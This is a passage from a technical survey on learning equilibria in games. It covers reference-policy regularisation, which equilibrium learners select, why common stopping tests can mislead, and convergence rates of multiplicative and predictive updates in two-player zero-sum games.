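which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a uniform reference it equals ln m − S(xₖ), so the penalty has the same effect as the ordinary entropy bonus. At equilibrium, each action's probability is proportional to ρₖₐ exp(rₖₐ/τ).

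A player's error is then at most τ ln(1/ρₖₐ), where a is its best action. This bound replaces τ ln m, and it can be much larger if the reference gives that action very low probability. But a good reference can remove the error altogether. If ρ is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating from it even without a penalty, so it is also an equilibrium of the regularised game at every temperature.

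Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, extend this to references that are only close to equilibrium. They consider agents that continue to train during play and ask how much the extra training could harm a strategy that was already good. Their theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games. If the reference has exploitability ε, measured as NashConv, then the NashConv of the regularised equilibrium is at most

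ε + ‖R‖ √(4ε/τ),

where ‖R‖ is the largest payoff in absolute value, and τ is the regularisation weight that they write as η.

The proof starts from the penalty for moving away from the reference, which is τ times the players' divergence from it. The payoff gains that could offset this penalty add up to at most ε, so the sum of the two players' divergences is at most ε/τ. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities add up to at most √(2 KL), so a small divergence means similar probabilities. Finally, small changes in probabilities can change payoffs only by a correspondingly small amount.

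Unlike τ ln m, this bound loosens as the temperature falls, because a weaker penalty lets the players move further from the reference. Because of the square root, the bound is also small only when the reference's NashConv is very small. With payoffs of at most 1 and τ = 0.2, the bound is 0.045 for a reference with a NashConv of 0.0001 and 0.46 for one with a NashConv of 0.01. The bound is always larger than ε, so it limits how much training can increase exploitability but doesn't guarantee that training will reduce it.

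Kubicek and colleagues tested the idea in rock-paper-scissors and a biased version of matching pennies, with references whose exploitability was below 0.02. They trained each player on the assumption that the opponent followed the reference. The best response to a slightly unbalanced opponent is a pure strategy, which is highly exploitable. The trained strategies stayed near equilibrium when the reference was fixed, but drifted towards the exploitable best response when it moved with the learner. The theorem doesn't fully cover this use, because it assumes the players solve the whole game. When an agent retrains only for the situation it has reached, the bound holds within that part of the game, but exploitability in the full game can exceed it.

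### How the reference selects an equilibrium

Many zero-sum games have infinitely many equilibria. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any probability from zero to one third and still play an equilibrium strategy. All these equilibria have the same value and zero exploitability, but their divergences from the reference differ.

For one-shot zero-sum games with a fixed reference, an inequality in the proof by Kubicek and colleagues determines which equilibrium the players approach. Let x be the regularised equilibrium and y any Nash equilibrium, and add up the divergences of the two players. The inequality implies that

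0 ≤ τ [KL(y‖ρ) − KL(y‖x) − KL(x‖ρ)],

because a player using its part of y never gets less than the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Divergences are never negative, so KL(x‖ρ) ≤ KL(y‖ρ). At every temperature, the regularised equilibrium is at least as close to the reference as any Nash equilibrium is. If the reference gives every action positive probability, x approaches the set of Nash equilibria as τ goes to zero, so its limit must be the Nash equilibrium closest to the reference. With a uniform reference, that is the one with the highest entropy.

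Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, conjectures that the same rule holds for sequential games and for algorithms that periodically reset the reference to the current strategies. Leal ran such an algorithm from a uniform reference on 180 randomly generated one-shot games with known sets of equilibria. It reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in every game, to within 0.0006. CFR+, an established algorithm for solving poker games that averages its strategies over time, reached equilibria with lower entropy in 94 per cent of the games where both algorithms converged.

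Kuhn poker was a slight exception, with a bluffing probability of 0.180 instead of the predicted 0.201. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) argues that this is a removable artefact. Entropy is nearly flat around its maximum, so a strategy with entropy within 0.001 of the maximum can have a noticeably different bluffing probability from the strategy at the maximum.

A reference can also steer learners to a chosen equilibrium. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) set the initial reference to a target equilibrium in five small games that allow exact calculation. Even with periodic resets, the learners ended on average within 0.007 of the target, with a median NashConv of 0.00005. To separate the effect of the reference from that of the starting point, Leal started Kuhn poker learners at a bluffing probability of 0.05 with a reference at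 0.30, and then swapped the two. Both times the learners moved to the reference.

Steering was less precise near the edge of the equilibrium set in one game, where a request for 0.32 led to 0.186. It also left the learners more exploitable when the reference was fixed and not an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, lowering the temperature (the regularisation weight) from 2.0 to 0.35 moved the learners towards the predicted equilibrium and reduced their median NashConv from 0.25 to 0.085. At a temperature of 0.25, learning became unstable before the reference's influence on exploitability had disappeared, and NashConv rose again to 0.195.

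In a zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium makes no difference against an opponent who plays a best response, and Leal found only small differences against weaker opponents. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium reached from a uniform reference did better than the one from CFR+ against all 25 flawed opponents tested, but by less than 0.02. In two of the one-shot games, the CFR+ equilibrium did better against 17 of the 25. In general-sum games, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, so the choice of reference could matter much more.

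## Stopping tests that mislead

Players who know their exact action payoffs can certify low exploitability with the projected gradient or the tangent residual. Training code often tracks the gradient with respect to a network's parameters, the size of the last update, or the score of a trained opponent instead, because the learning algorithm already produces them. With exact payoffs, none of these is positive at an equilibrium. But a stopping test requires that low values occur only near an equilibrium, and most of these quantities don't meet that requirement.

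### Gradients in softmax parameters

A neural network usually produces a score θₐ for each action a, and a softmax of the scores gives the probabilities xₐ. Raising θₐ raises the probability of action a at rate xₐ(1 − xₐ) and lowers every other probability xⱼ at rate xₐxⱼ. If action a has expected payoff rₐ and the player's average payoff is u, the payoff changes at rate

∂u/∂θₐ = xₐ (rₐ − u).

Near a pure strategy, every entry of this gradient is small because the rare actions have small xₐ and the common action has a payoff close to the average. This happens whether or not the pure strategy is good.

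In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, where defecting is always better by 1, a player who defects with probability p has gradient entries p(1 − p) and −p(1 − p). The gradient has length 0.00014 at both p = 0.9999 and p = 0.0001, but the exploitability is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.9999 in the second. A test that stops when the length falls below 0.001 would accept both profiles. An entropy bonus barely helps, because its contribution to the gradient is also multiplied by xₐ. With τ = 0.1, the length at p = 0.0001 rises only to 0.00027.

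The small gradient also slows learning. With a step size of 0.1, a softmax learner that starts at p = 0.01 takes about 540 steps to reach an even split, and one that starts at p = 0.0001 takes about 50,000. Gradient ascent on the probabilities takes ten steps from either start.

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows how slow convergence can be with many states, even for a single agent with exact gradients. In its example, a decision problem with at most three actions per state, the agent starts from uniform play. The number of steps it needs to come within 0.07 of the optimal value is at least a power of the number of states, with an exponent that grows exponentially with the agent's planning horizon. The delay builds up along a chain of states, where the time each state takes is at least roughly the time needed by the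 state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5.

A test based on gradient length would also fail on a run like this. If the step size η is small enough, each step raises the payoff by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. The total rise is bounded, so in a run that long the gradient must at some point be almost zero while the agent is still far from optimal.

In a one-shot game, the test can be fixed by dividing each entry of the softmax gradient by the action's probability, xₐ. This gives the action's advantage, rₐ − u, and the largest advantage is the player's exploitability. Since no probability exceeds 1, the largest undivided entry is never greater than the exploitability. A large softmax gradient in the original game therefore proves that a player can gain by deviating, but a small one doesn't rule out a large gain.

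### Small changes between iterates

Another common rule stops training when the strategies have almost stopped changing. This can mislead because an update is a step size multiplied by a direction, so a small step size makes any update small. In matching pennies with Even showing heads with probability 0.6 and Odd with probability 0.7, a step size of 0.0001 changes Even's probability by only 0.00004 and Odd's by 0.00002, although the exploitability is still 0.32.

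When step sizes shrink over time, the change in strategies per round can shrink to zero while the players keep circling. Suppose the players start at distance 0.1 from the equilibrium of matching pennies and use step size 1/(2t) in round t. Each round multiplies their squared distance by 1 + 1/t², so they move outward but stay within 0.2 of the equilibrium. The total angle they turn through is infinite, so they never settle. After 1,000 rounds the strategy pair moves by less than 0.0002 per round, but NashConv is at least 0.38.

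Deep reinforcement learning has several mechanisms that can keep updates small. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, trained PPO agents with a learning rate that shrinks during the run and a clipping rule that limits each update. Small updates late in such a run may reflect only the learning-rate schedule.

For plain projected gradient steps with exact gradients, dividing the change by η solves the problem. This gives the residual for a step of size γ = η, so the earlier upper bound on exploitability applies. In the example above, dividing Even's change by η gives a bound of 0.8, as the projected gradient did. With momentum, clipping or adaptive step sizes, the update no longer has this simple relation to the gradient.

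### Payoffs that are not concave

If payoffs are not concave in each player's own strategy, a zero projected gradient establishes only a first-order Nash equilibrium, at which no player can improve to first order by a small feasible change. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) note in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* that this is weaker than requiring each player to play a global best response.

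They also call a point that satisfies the first-order condition a "local Nash equilibrium", a name that can suggest too much. Suppose a player chooses a number s between 0 and 1 and receives a payoff of (s − 0.4)². At s = 0 the gradient points out of the interval, so the condition holds, but moving to s = 1 would raise the payoff from 0.16 to 0.36. The condition also holds at s = 0.4, where the gradient is zero and the payoff is at its minimum.

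Games with several states are usually not concave in this sense. In a Markov game, the players' actions in each state determine both their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies a mixed strategy for every state. For example, suppose a player starts in one room, moves to a second with probability p, and there collects a payoff of 1 with probability q. The expected payoff is pq. At p = q = 0 both partial derivatives are zero, because changing either probability alone leaves the payoff at 0, yet the player could gain 1 by raising both to 1.

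A property called gradient domination rules out such traps if every state has a positive chance of a visit under every policy. Its proof compares two ways of weighting the same advantages. Let A(s, a) be what the player gains by taking action a once in state s and then returning to the current policy. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to s under the current policy, and d′(s) the number under some alternative, with later visits discounted if the game discounts later payoffs. The other players keep their policies. The gain from switching to the alternative is then

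Σₛ d′(s) × (average advantage in s of the alternative's actions),

which is at most Σₛ d′(s) maxₐ A(s, a). The payoff gradient weights advantages by visits under the current policy instead, so the largest gain it predicts for any change of policy is

G = Σₛ d(s) maxₐ A(s, a).

If d′(s) is at most C times d(s) for every s, the true gain is at most C·G. So G is zero only when the player is already playing a best response, even though the payoff is not concave.

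In *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) state this property for stochastic games (another name for Markov games) with any number of players and any payoffs, so a policy profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it satisfies the first-order condition. In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) extend the result to payoffs that are concave functions of how often the players visit each state and take each action there. They prove that if the gain estimated from the gradient is at most ε, the profile is a Cε-Nash equilibrium.

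The constant C, the distribution mismatch coefficient, can be very large. Suppose the player in the two-room example starts in the second room one time in a hundred. At p = q = 0, the gain predicted from the gradient is only 0.01, because the player can collect the payoff only when starting in that room. A player who always moves on and collects visits the second room 100 times as often, so C = 100 and the bound is 1, exactly what the player could gain. Barakat and colleagues give an upper limit on C, which they call loose, of 1/((1 − γ) × the smallest starting probability of any state), where γ is the factor by which the game discounts each later step. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100,000. Using it to guarantee exploitability below 0.01 requires a predicted gain below 0.0000001. The true C is hard to compute because it is a maximum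 over policies.

Kalogiannis and Farina, in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, control the constant through forced exploration. They study two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, where payoffs are concave in the probabilities of whole sequences of actions but not in the probabilities at each decision point. At the start of each game, a player flips a biased coin. On heads, the player picks one of its decision points at random, plays the actions that lead towards it, and then returns to its policy. This guarantees a minimum chance of making the moves that lead to each decision point. For softmax policies, they also limit how far apart the scores can be, which keeps every action's probability above a minimum and avoids the vanishing gradients described above.

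Even where gradient domination holds, it applies to one player at a time. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) points out that in games where the players' incentives follow a single common function, the property leads only to a stationary point of that function, which may not be its maximum. The players may therefore be at an equilibrium when another would be better for all of them.

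### Squares of sampled gradients

When players observe sampled payoffs, noise also inflates the squared length of their estimated gradients, because for any random quantity Y, the average of Y² exceeds the square of the average by the variance of Y. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, Even's true projected gradient is zero. But in each round either heads would have won and tails lost, or the reverse, so the projected gradient from one round is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Its squared length is always 2, so averaging squared lengths over more rounds still gives 2. Averaging the gradients of 100 rounds before squaring reduces the expected value to 0.02.

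NashConv has a similar bias if players estimate it from sampled actions. In matching pennies, the best reply to a single observed action always wins 1, so the estimate is 2 (1 for each player) at every profile, including the equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues found the same problem in Chicken, where the sampled version of NashConv did not show the mixed equilibrium.

The remedy is to draw two independent samples of the projected gradient and take their inner product. Because the samples are independent, the inner product averages to the squared length of the true projected gradient. In matching pennies at equilibrium, the product is 2 if Odd shows the same side in both samples and −2 otherwise, which averages to zero. The entropy bonus adds no noise, because each player knows its own probabilities.

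Gemp and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the gradients. For each, the table gives formulas for the resources required and the range, assuming n players with m actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and equal weight on all players. The figures in brackets are for four players with ten actions each.

| Gradient estimate | Payoffs needed per loss estimate | Range of the loss estimate |
|---|---|---|
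| Exact average over all joint actions | n·mⁿ (40,000) | ±nm/4 (±10) |
| Sample the others' actions, try all of one's own | 2nm (80) | ±nm/4 (±10) |
| Sample one's own action too | 2n (8) | ±nm³/4 (±1,000) |

The estimate that takes the least work per sample can take the most work overall, because a worst-case guarantee requires a number of estimates proportional to the square of their range. In the example, sampling one's own action as well cuts the work per estimate by a factor of ten but requires 10,000 times as many estimates.

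An unbiased estimate is also not enough for a certificate, because a single estimate can be far too low, or even negative. Gemp and colleagues add a margin for sampling error that shrinks like 1/√T after T samples. The exploitability bound depends on the square root of the loss, so close to equilibrium it shrinks only like T^(−1/4). In matching pennies, if the estimated squared length is exactly zero after 10,000 pairs of samples, the margin for 95 per cent confidence still leaves a bound of 0.31 on Even's possible gain. Reducing that bound to 0.031 takes 100 million pairs. In a game this small, averaging the payoffs first works better. After 10,000 rounds, Even knows the difference between its two actions' payoffs to within 0.054 with the same confidence, and that difference bounds the possible gain directly.

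Unbiased estimates matter more for training on the loss, where a biased estimate can move the minimum, but their noise is a drawback there too. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, replaced the two-sample loss with Nash Advantage Loss, which reduced the variance of the estimated loss by several orders of magnitude in their experiments. Nanjing University's *Research Update (XVI)* explains that the new loss avoids multiplying two random estimates together and is designed to have an unbiased gradient, which is all that common optimisers need. The original loss's exploitability bound therefore doesn't apply to this substitute, and a player who trains on it needs a separate stopping test.

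### Exploitability against a trained opponent

In large games, researchers often train an opponent against a fixed agent and report how much the opponent wins. Exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, so no particular opponent can win more than that. In the matching-pennies example, Even's best response to Odd is always heads, which gains 0.32. If training finds a strategy that shows heads 80 per cent of the time, the measured gain is 0.16. If training fails completely and produces a strategy that always shows tails, the measured gain is −0.48.

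A low reading can therefore mean either that the agent is hard to exploit or that the opponent trained badly. A high reading shows that the agent is exploitable, apart from sampling error in the matches, because the opponent has found a strategy that beats it. Winning matches against other agents doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit either. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock wins every match against opponents that always play scissors but loses every match to one that always plays paper.

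Rudolph and colleagues surveyed how earlier papers on deep learning in such games measured their agents. Most exact figures came from small games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets (situations that a player can distinguish). For larger games, papers usually used approximate exploitability or matches between agents. Rudolph and colleagues also repeated an earlier approximate measurement of an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent in two board games with hidden moves. They got about 0.14 and 0.20, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 in the original paper. This agreement supports their implementation of the algorithm, but the opponents trained for the two measurements could have missed the same weakness.

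The same researchers wrote software that computes exact best responses in five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. It represents each strategy by the probabilities of its action sequences, which takes roughly a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. It computes each sequence's payoff against the fixed opponent, then chooses the best actions in one pass through the player's information states. The calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware. The researchers define exploitability as half of NashConv, which is the average of the two players' possible gains, so their figure can be as little as half of the exploitability ε used here.

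### What each test bounds

Unless the table states otherwise, its upper bounds from gradients assume exact gradients. All entries refer to the original game. In a one-shot game, an upper bound computed from regularised gradients therefore needs an extra τ ln m.

| Test | Bound on a player's possible gain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| √2 × length of projected gradient | Upper | Payoff concave in own strategy |
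| Largest softmax-gradient entry | Lower | One-shot game, no entropy bonus |
| Largest softmax-gradient entry after dividing each by its action's probability | Exact | One-shot game, no entropy bonus |
| Change between iterates | Neither | |
| Change divided by step size, with the earlier correction factor | Upper | Plain projected gradient steps, concave payoff |
| Zero projected gradient, payoff not concave | Neither | |
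| Gain predicted by the gradient × C | Upper | Markov game, every state visited under every policy |
| √2 × root of the average squared sampled gradient | Upper in the limit of many samples, but may never approach zero | Concave payoff, unbiased samples |
| √2 × root of the two-sample estimate | Neither without a margin; upper with the chosen confidence once the margin is added | Concave payoff, independent samples |
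| Gain of a trained opponent | Lower | Enough matches to measure the gain |
| Gain of an exact best response | Exact | Game small enough to compute it |

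## Two-player zero-sum games: how temperature sets the speed

In two-player zero-sum games, independent learners reach the QRE, which is nearly a Nash equilibrium at low temperature, so the third and fourth premises both hold. The number of steps they need is proportional to 1/τ² if they respond to the opponent's current strategy, but only roughly proportional to 1/τ if they first predict the opponent's next strategy.

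### The multiplicative update

Ordinary gradient steps work badly with an entropy bonus, because its gradient grows without limit near the edge of the strategy space. The usual remedy is to measure the size of a step by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of Euclidean distance. From the current strategy xₖ, player k moves to the strategy z that maximises

⟨rₖ − τ ln xₖ, z⟩ − (1/η) KL(z‖xₖ),

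where rₖ lists the expected payoffs of the player's actions. The first term is the gain that the regularised gradient predicts, and the second is a penalty for moving far. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to all the probabilities are equal, which gives

zₐ ∝ xₖₐ^(1−ητ) exp(η rₖₐ).

Each player needs only its own payoffs and probabilities to update. If ητ = 1, the player's next strategy is the softmax response and doesn't depend on its current strategy. If ητ is smaller, older payoffs also count, and a payoff from s rounds ago has weight (1 − ητ)^s in the logarithms of the probabilities. The player's memory therefore lasts about 1/(ητ) rounds. At τ = 0, all past payoffs count equally.

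### Matching pennies near the equilibrium

Let p be the logarithm of Even's probability of heads divided by Even's probability of tails, and let q be the same for Odd. Both are zero at the even split, which is the QRE at every temperature. If Odd shows heads with probability 1/2 + b, heads earns Even 4b more than tails, and close to the even split 4b is almost equal to q. The multiplicative update then becomes

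p → (1 − ητ)p + ηq, q → (1 − ητ)q − ηp.

Squaring and adding shows that each round multiplies the squared distance p² + q² by

(1 − ητ)² + η².

At each step, the entropy bonus reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by a fraction of about 2ητ, and the overshoot of a finite step increases it by a fraction η². The distance shrinks only if η < 2τ/(1 + τ²), so the step size has to shrink with the temperature. The best choice is η = τ/(1 + τ²), which multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + τ²) per step and so reduces the distance by a fraction of about τ²/2. With this choice, the players need 463 steps to come ten times closer to equilibrium at τ = 0.1, and about 46,000 at τ = 0.01.

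### A proof for every two-player zero-sum game

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues proved in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...* (2022) that this update converges in all such games. Their version, magnetic mirror descent, applies the entropy bonus to the new strategy instead of using the bonus's gradient at the old one. They showed that the two versions differ only in step size, with a step of η in magnetic mirror descent equivalent to a step of η/(1 + ητ) in the update above.

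Let ‖A‖ be the largest absolute payoff, and let D be the sum of the two players' KL divergences KL(x\*‖x), where x\* is the QRE and x is the current profile. The theorem guarantees that if η ≤ τ/‖A‖², every step divides D by at least 1 + ητ.

The step-size condition comes from balancing two effects, as in matching pennies. The entropy bonus lowers the new value of D by ητ times the sum of D and the reverse divergence, KL(x‖x\*), both taken at the new profile. The overshoot arises because each player responds to a strategy that the opponent is about to leave. It raises D by at most half the squared distance that the players move, plus η²‖A‖²/2 times their squared distance from the QRE. The penalty for moving far cancels the first part. The reverse divergence cancels the second, provided that η²‖A‖² is at most ητ, which is the condition in the theorem. What remains is

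(1 + ητ) × (new D) ≤ (old D).

Matching pennies shows that no better factor is possible for this update in general. In that game ‖A‖ = 1, so the largest step the theorem allows is η = τ. This corresponds to a step of τ/(1 + τ²) in the original update, which is the best step found above. The guaranteed factor, 1/(1 + τ²), also matches the one found above, because KL divergence is proportional to squared distance near the equilibrium.

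Sokota and colleagues tested the method on four one-shot games taken from positions in the board game Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player. The divergence from the QRE fell exponentially in all of them. The theorem also covers penalties for moving away from a reference policy. Reference policies that change during training matter mainly for trained agents.

### Networks of zero-sum games

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) extends convergence to games with more than two players. The players are nodes of a graph, and every pair of neighbours plays a two-player game. Each player uses the same strategy against all its neighbours, and a weighted sum of all the players' payoffs is always zero. The learning rule is a continuous-time form of Q-learning, the limit of the multiplicative update as the step size goes to zero.

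They prove that if every player has a positive temperature, such a network has exactly one QRE, even when it has many Nash equilibria with different payoffs. If x\* is the QRE, wₖ is player k's weight and τₖ its temperature, then

d/dt Σ wₖ KL(x\*ₖ‖xₖ) = −Σ wₖτₖ [KL(x\*ₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖x\*ₖ)].

The weighted divergence therefore shrinks at a rate no lower than the lowest temperature. This rate is proportional to τ instead of τ² because infinitesimal steps don't overshoot. With finite steps of size η, one unit of learning time takes 1/η steps. The plain update requires η to be of order τ, so the total number of steps is again proportional to 1/τ².

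All the players must explore. Leonardos and colleagues show networks that settle into permanent cycles when some players have zero temperature.

If the weights are equal, the proof for magnetic mirror descent also covers finite steps in these networks. It requires only that the joint gradient field be monotone, which is true of zero-sum networks, and that there be a limit on how fast the gradients change. If no player has more than d neighbours, a step size of τ/(d²‖A‖²) is small enough. The guarantee can therefore require steps a hundred times smaller when each player has ten neighbours than in a two-player game.

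### How prediction changes τ² to τ

Learning is slow at low temperatures mostly because controlling the overshoot requires small steps. Cen and colleagues avoid this by starting from a hypothetical rule, the implicit update, which changes the multiplicative update so that each player uses the payoffs against the opponent's next strategy instead of the current one. Players cannot follow this rule directly, because each would need to know the other's next strategy first.

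The implicit update has a short convergence proof. Let x be the current profile, x⁺ the next one and x\* the QRE. Take logarithms of the update and of the softmax formula for the QRE, subtract τη times the second from the first, and take the inner product with x⁺ − x\*. The payoffs contribute η⟨r(x⁺) − r(x\*), x⁺ − x\*⟩, which is zero in any two-player zero-sum game. The other terms rearrange to

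KL(x\*‖x⁺) = (1 − ητ) KL(x\*‖x) − (1 − ητ) KL(x⁺‖x) − ητ KL(x⁺‖x\*).

For η up to 1/τ, the last two terms are never positive. Each step therefore multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ητ, and at η = 1/τ a single step reaches the QRE.

The predictive update of Cen and colleagues is a practical approximation of this in two passes. Both players first make an ordinary multiplicative update to obtain trial strategies. They then update again from their original strategies, using their payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy. The trial strategy differs from the opponent's true next strategy, but for η ≤ 1/(τ + 2‖A‖) the error is small enough to keep the factor of 1 − ητ. The step size no longer has to shrink with the temperature. With payoffs of at most 1 and a low temperature, η can be almost 1/2, so each step reduces the divergence by a fraction of about τ/2.

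A second version, a form of optimistic multiplicative weights, reuses the payoffs from the previous trial instead of making the first payoff evaluation. This halves the evaluations per step, but the step size can be only about half as large, so the total number of evaluations is similar.

In matching pennies, the predictive update multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ητ − η²)² + η²(1 − ητ)².

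At τ = 0 this equals 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any step size below 1. The predictive update therefore moves the players towards equilibrium even without the entropy bonus. The table compares the number of steps needed to reduce the distance to equilibrium tenfold from a nearby starting point. The plain update uses its best step size, and the predictive update uses the largest step size that the theorem allows.

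| τ | Plain update | Predictive update, guaranteed | Predictive update, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 463 | 95 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 924 | 22 |

The temperature hardly affects the actual speed here because each player's strategy strongly affects the other's payoffs. In other games, some changes of strategy don't affect the other player's payoffs. If a player has two identical actions, for example, only the entropy bonus equalises their probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is multiplied by exactly 1 − ητ at each step, so convergence to the QRE takes time proportional to 1/τ even with prediction.

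Cen and colleagues ran both of their methods on randomly generated games with 100 actions per player, using η = 0.1. The two methods performed almost identically, and both converged faster at higher temperatures. If the players use different temperatures, the highest limits the step size and the lowest determines the guaranteed speed.

The third premise requires a small regularised projected gradient. A small divergence doesn't guarantee this, because the gradient contains logarithms that can be large for rare actions. Cen and colleagues therefore also bound how far each action's log-probability is from its value at the QRE. The largest of these differences shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ητ)^(t/2), up to a constant. The payoffs and the regularised projected gradient converge at the same rate, so a player who monitors the gradient will eventually see it fall below any chosen threshold.

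If the opponent plays a fixed strategy instead of following the same rule, the player converges to the softmax response at the same speed. Against an arbitrary sequence of strategies, the one-evaluation version with a step size of 1/((t + 1)τ) in round t has regret of at most order ln T in the regularised game after T rounds. With τ of order √(ln T/T), regret in the original game is at most of order √(T ln T). Methods that evaluate payoffs twice per step often lack such a guarantee.

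### How many steps to an approximate Nash equilibrium

Suppose the players want a NashConv of at most ε, which also limits exploitability to ε. Let M = ln m₁ + ln m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of actions. Cen and colleagues set

τ = ε/(4M).

The entropy bonuses then change the payoff of any profile by at most ε/4, so NashConv in the original game exceeds NashConv in the regularised game by at most ε/2. It remains to bring the regularised NashConv below ε/2. After t steps from uniform play, its value at the trial strategies is at most

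(1/η + 2‖A‖²/τ)(1 − ητ)^(t−1) M.

With η close to 1/(2‖A‖), solving for t gives about 8M‖A‖/ε steps, times a logarithmic factor. Cen and colleagues write this as Õ(‖A‖/ε), where the tilde hides logarithms. The number of actions enters only through logarithms, so even a very large number of actions adds little to the time.

In a two-by-two game with payoffs between −1 and 1, M is 1.386. For ε = 0.1, the temperature is 0.018 and the guarantee requires about 900 steps. For ε = 0.01, it requires about 14,000 steps. The increase is more than tenfold because of the logarithm.

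A slightly tighter argument halves these step counts. The entropy of a best response is never negative, a fact also used in the bound for the projected gradient, so the bonuses raise NashConv by at most τM rather than 2τM. The players can therefore double the temperature and still reach the target, in about 410 and 6,600 steps.

The approach also works for zero-sum Markov games. With discount factor γ, Cen and colleagues prove that it reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium after about 1/((1 − γ)³ε) steps, again up to logarithmic factors.

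### Is the entropy bonus necessary?

Prediction alone was enough for convergence in matching pennies, so one could object that the entropy bonus is unnecessary. Several gradient methods have last-iterate convergence guarantees without the bonus (τ = 0), and these guarantees hold in every monotone game whose gradients change at a bounded rate.

Cai and colleagues proved such a guarantee for the extragradient method, which makes the same two passes as the predictive update but with ordinary projected steps. With a small enough step size, every round reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by a fixed share of the squared length of the trial step. The total reduction is limited, so after T rounds the shortest trial step has length at most a constant times 1/√T. A short trial step implies a small tangent residual. The tangent residual never increases under this method, so it is at least as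 small at the last iterate, whose exploitability therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The same rate holds for optimistic gradient, which reuses old payoffs, and is the best possible for both methods.

Cai and Zheng's accelerated optimistic gradient method converges at a rate of 1/T, the best possible for any method that uses only gradients. In round t, it adds a pull towards the starting point with strength 1/(t + 1). For step sizes η up to 1/(√6 L), NashConv after T rounds is at most 55D²/(ηT), where D is the diameter of the joint strategy space and L is the maximum rate at which the gradients change. They note that the pull acts like an extra strongly convex loss that fades over time. The method therefore still relies on a form of regularisation, although it has no entropy bonus or fixed temperature.

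The next table compares the guarantees in two-by-two games with payoffs between −1 and 1, when both players start with an even split between their two actions. For the plain update, Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a bound on NashConv.

| Method | τ | Payoff evaluations per step | Steps for ε = 0.1 | Steps for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplicative | 0.36ε | 1 | 5,900 | 950,000 |
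| Predictive | 0.36ε | 2 | 410 | 6,600 |
| Extragradient | 0 | 2 | 26,000 | 2,600,000 |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | 0 | 1 | 11,000 | 110,000 |

The accelerated method's guarantee contains no logarithm, so it is better than the predictive update's for very small ε, but its constant is so large that this happens only once ε falls to around 10⁻⁴². These are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs can be much faster. Optimistic gradient even converges exponentially in finite zero-sum games, but Cai and colleagues point out that the rate depends on the game and can be extremely slow when there are many actions.

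The entropy bonus also has an advantage in games with many actions. With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.01, the predictive update needs about 91,000 steps, while the accelerated method's guarantee can require up to 54 million because L can be as large as 1,000. Entropy makes an even greater difference to optimistic multiplicative weights. This method has no last-iterate rate that holds across all zero-sum games at τ = 0, but the bonus guarantees the factor of 1 − ητ in all of them.

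### Choosing the temperature in advance

To reach the rate of about 1/T with entropy, players must choose the temperature according to the number of steps they plan to take. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) also object that players who know this number could simply run any low-regret algorithm and play their average strategies in the final round. A guarantee is more useful if it holds at every step and keeps improving.

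The objection is only partly convincing. Once players at a fixed temperature reach their target, the bound stays below it, so they can keep playing without losing the guarantee. But they can't get closer to a Nash equilibrium than the QRE allows.

Lowering the temperature during learning removes this limit, but the proven rate is only about T^(−1/4). *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) gave a rate of about 1/T for learners that adapt their regularisation as they go. Cai, Luo and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which leaves the rate valid only at some steps.

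Their own solution uses no temperature. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights privately and plays the average of its private strategies so far. The private algorithm needs the payoffs against the opponent's latest private strategy, but the player only sees payoffs against the opponent's average. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover the ones it needs in round t by multiplying the current payoffs by t and subtracting t − 1 times the previous ones. The averaged strategies they play then have a NashConv of order (ln m)/T at every step, where m is the largest number of actions. The result also holds for zero-sum networks.

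When players know their exact payoffs and can average their strategies, this is a better guarantee than entropy provides. But averaging is usually infeasible for neural networks, and multiplying payoffs by t also multiplies any errors in them. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* describes last-iterate convergence with exact gradients as well understood in several classes of games, but *The Harder Path* (2026) finds few results for players who see only noisy payoffs.

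### Plain gradients and players who take turns

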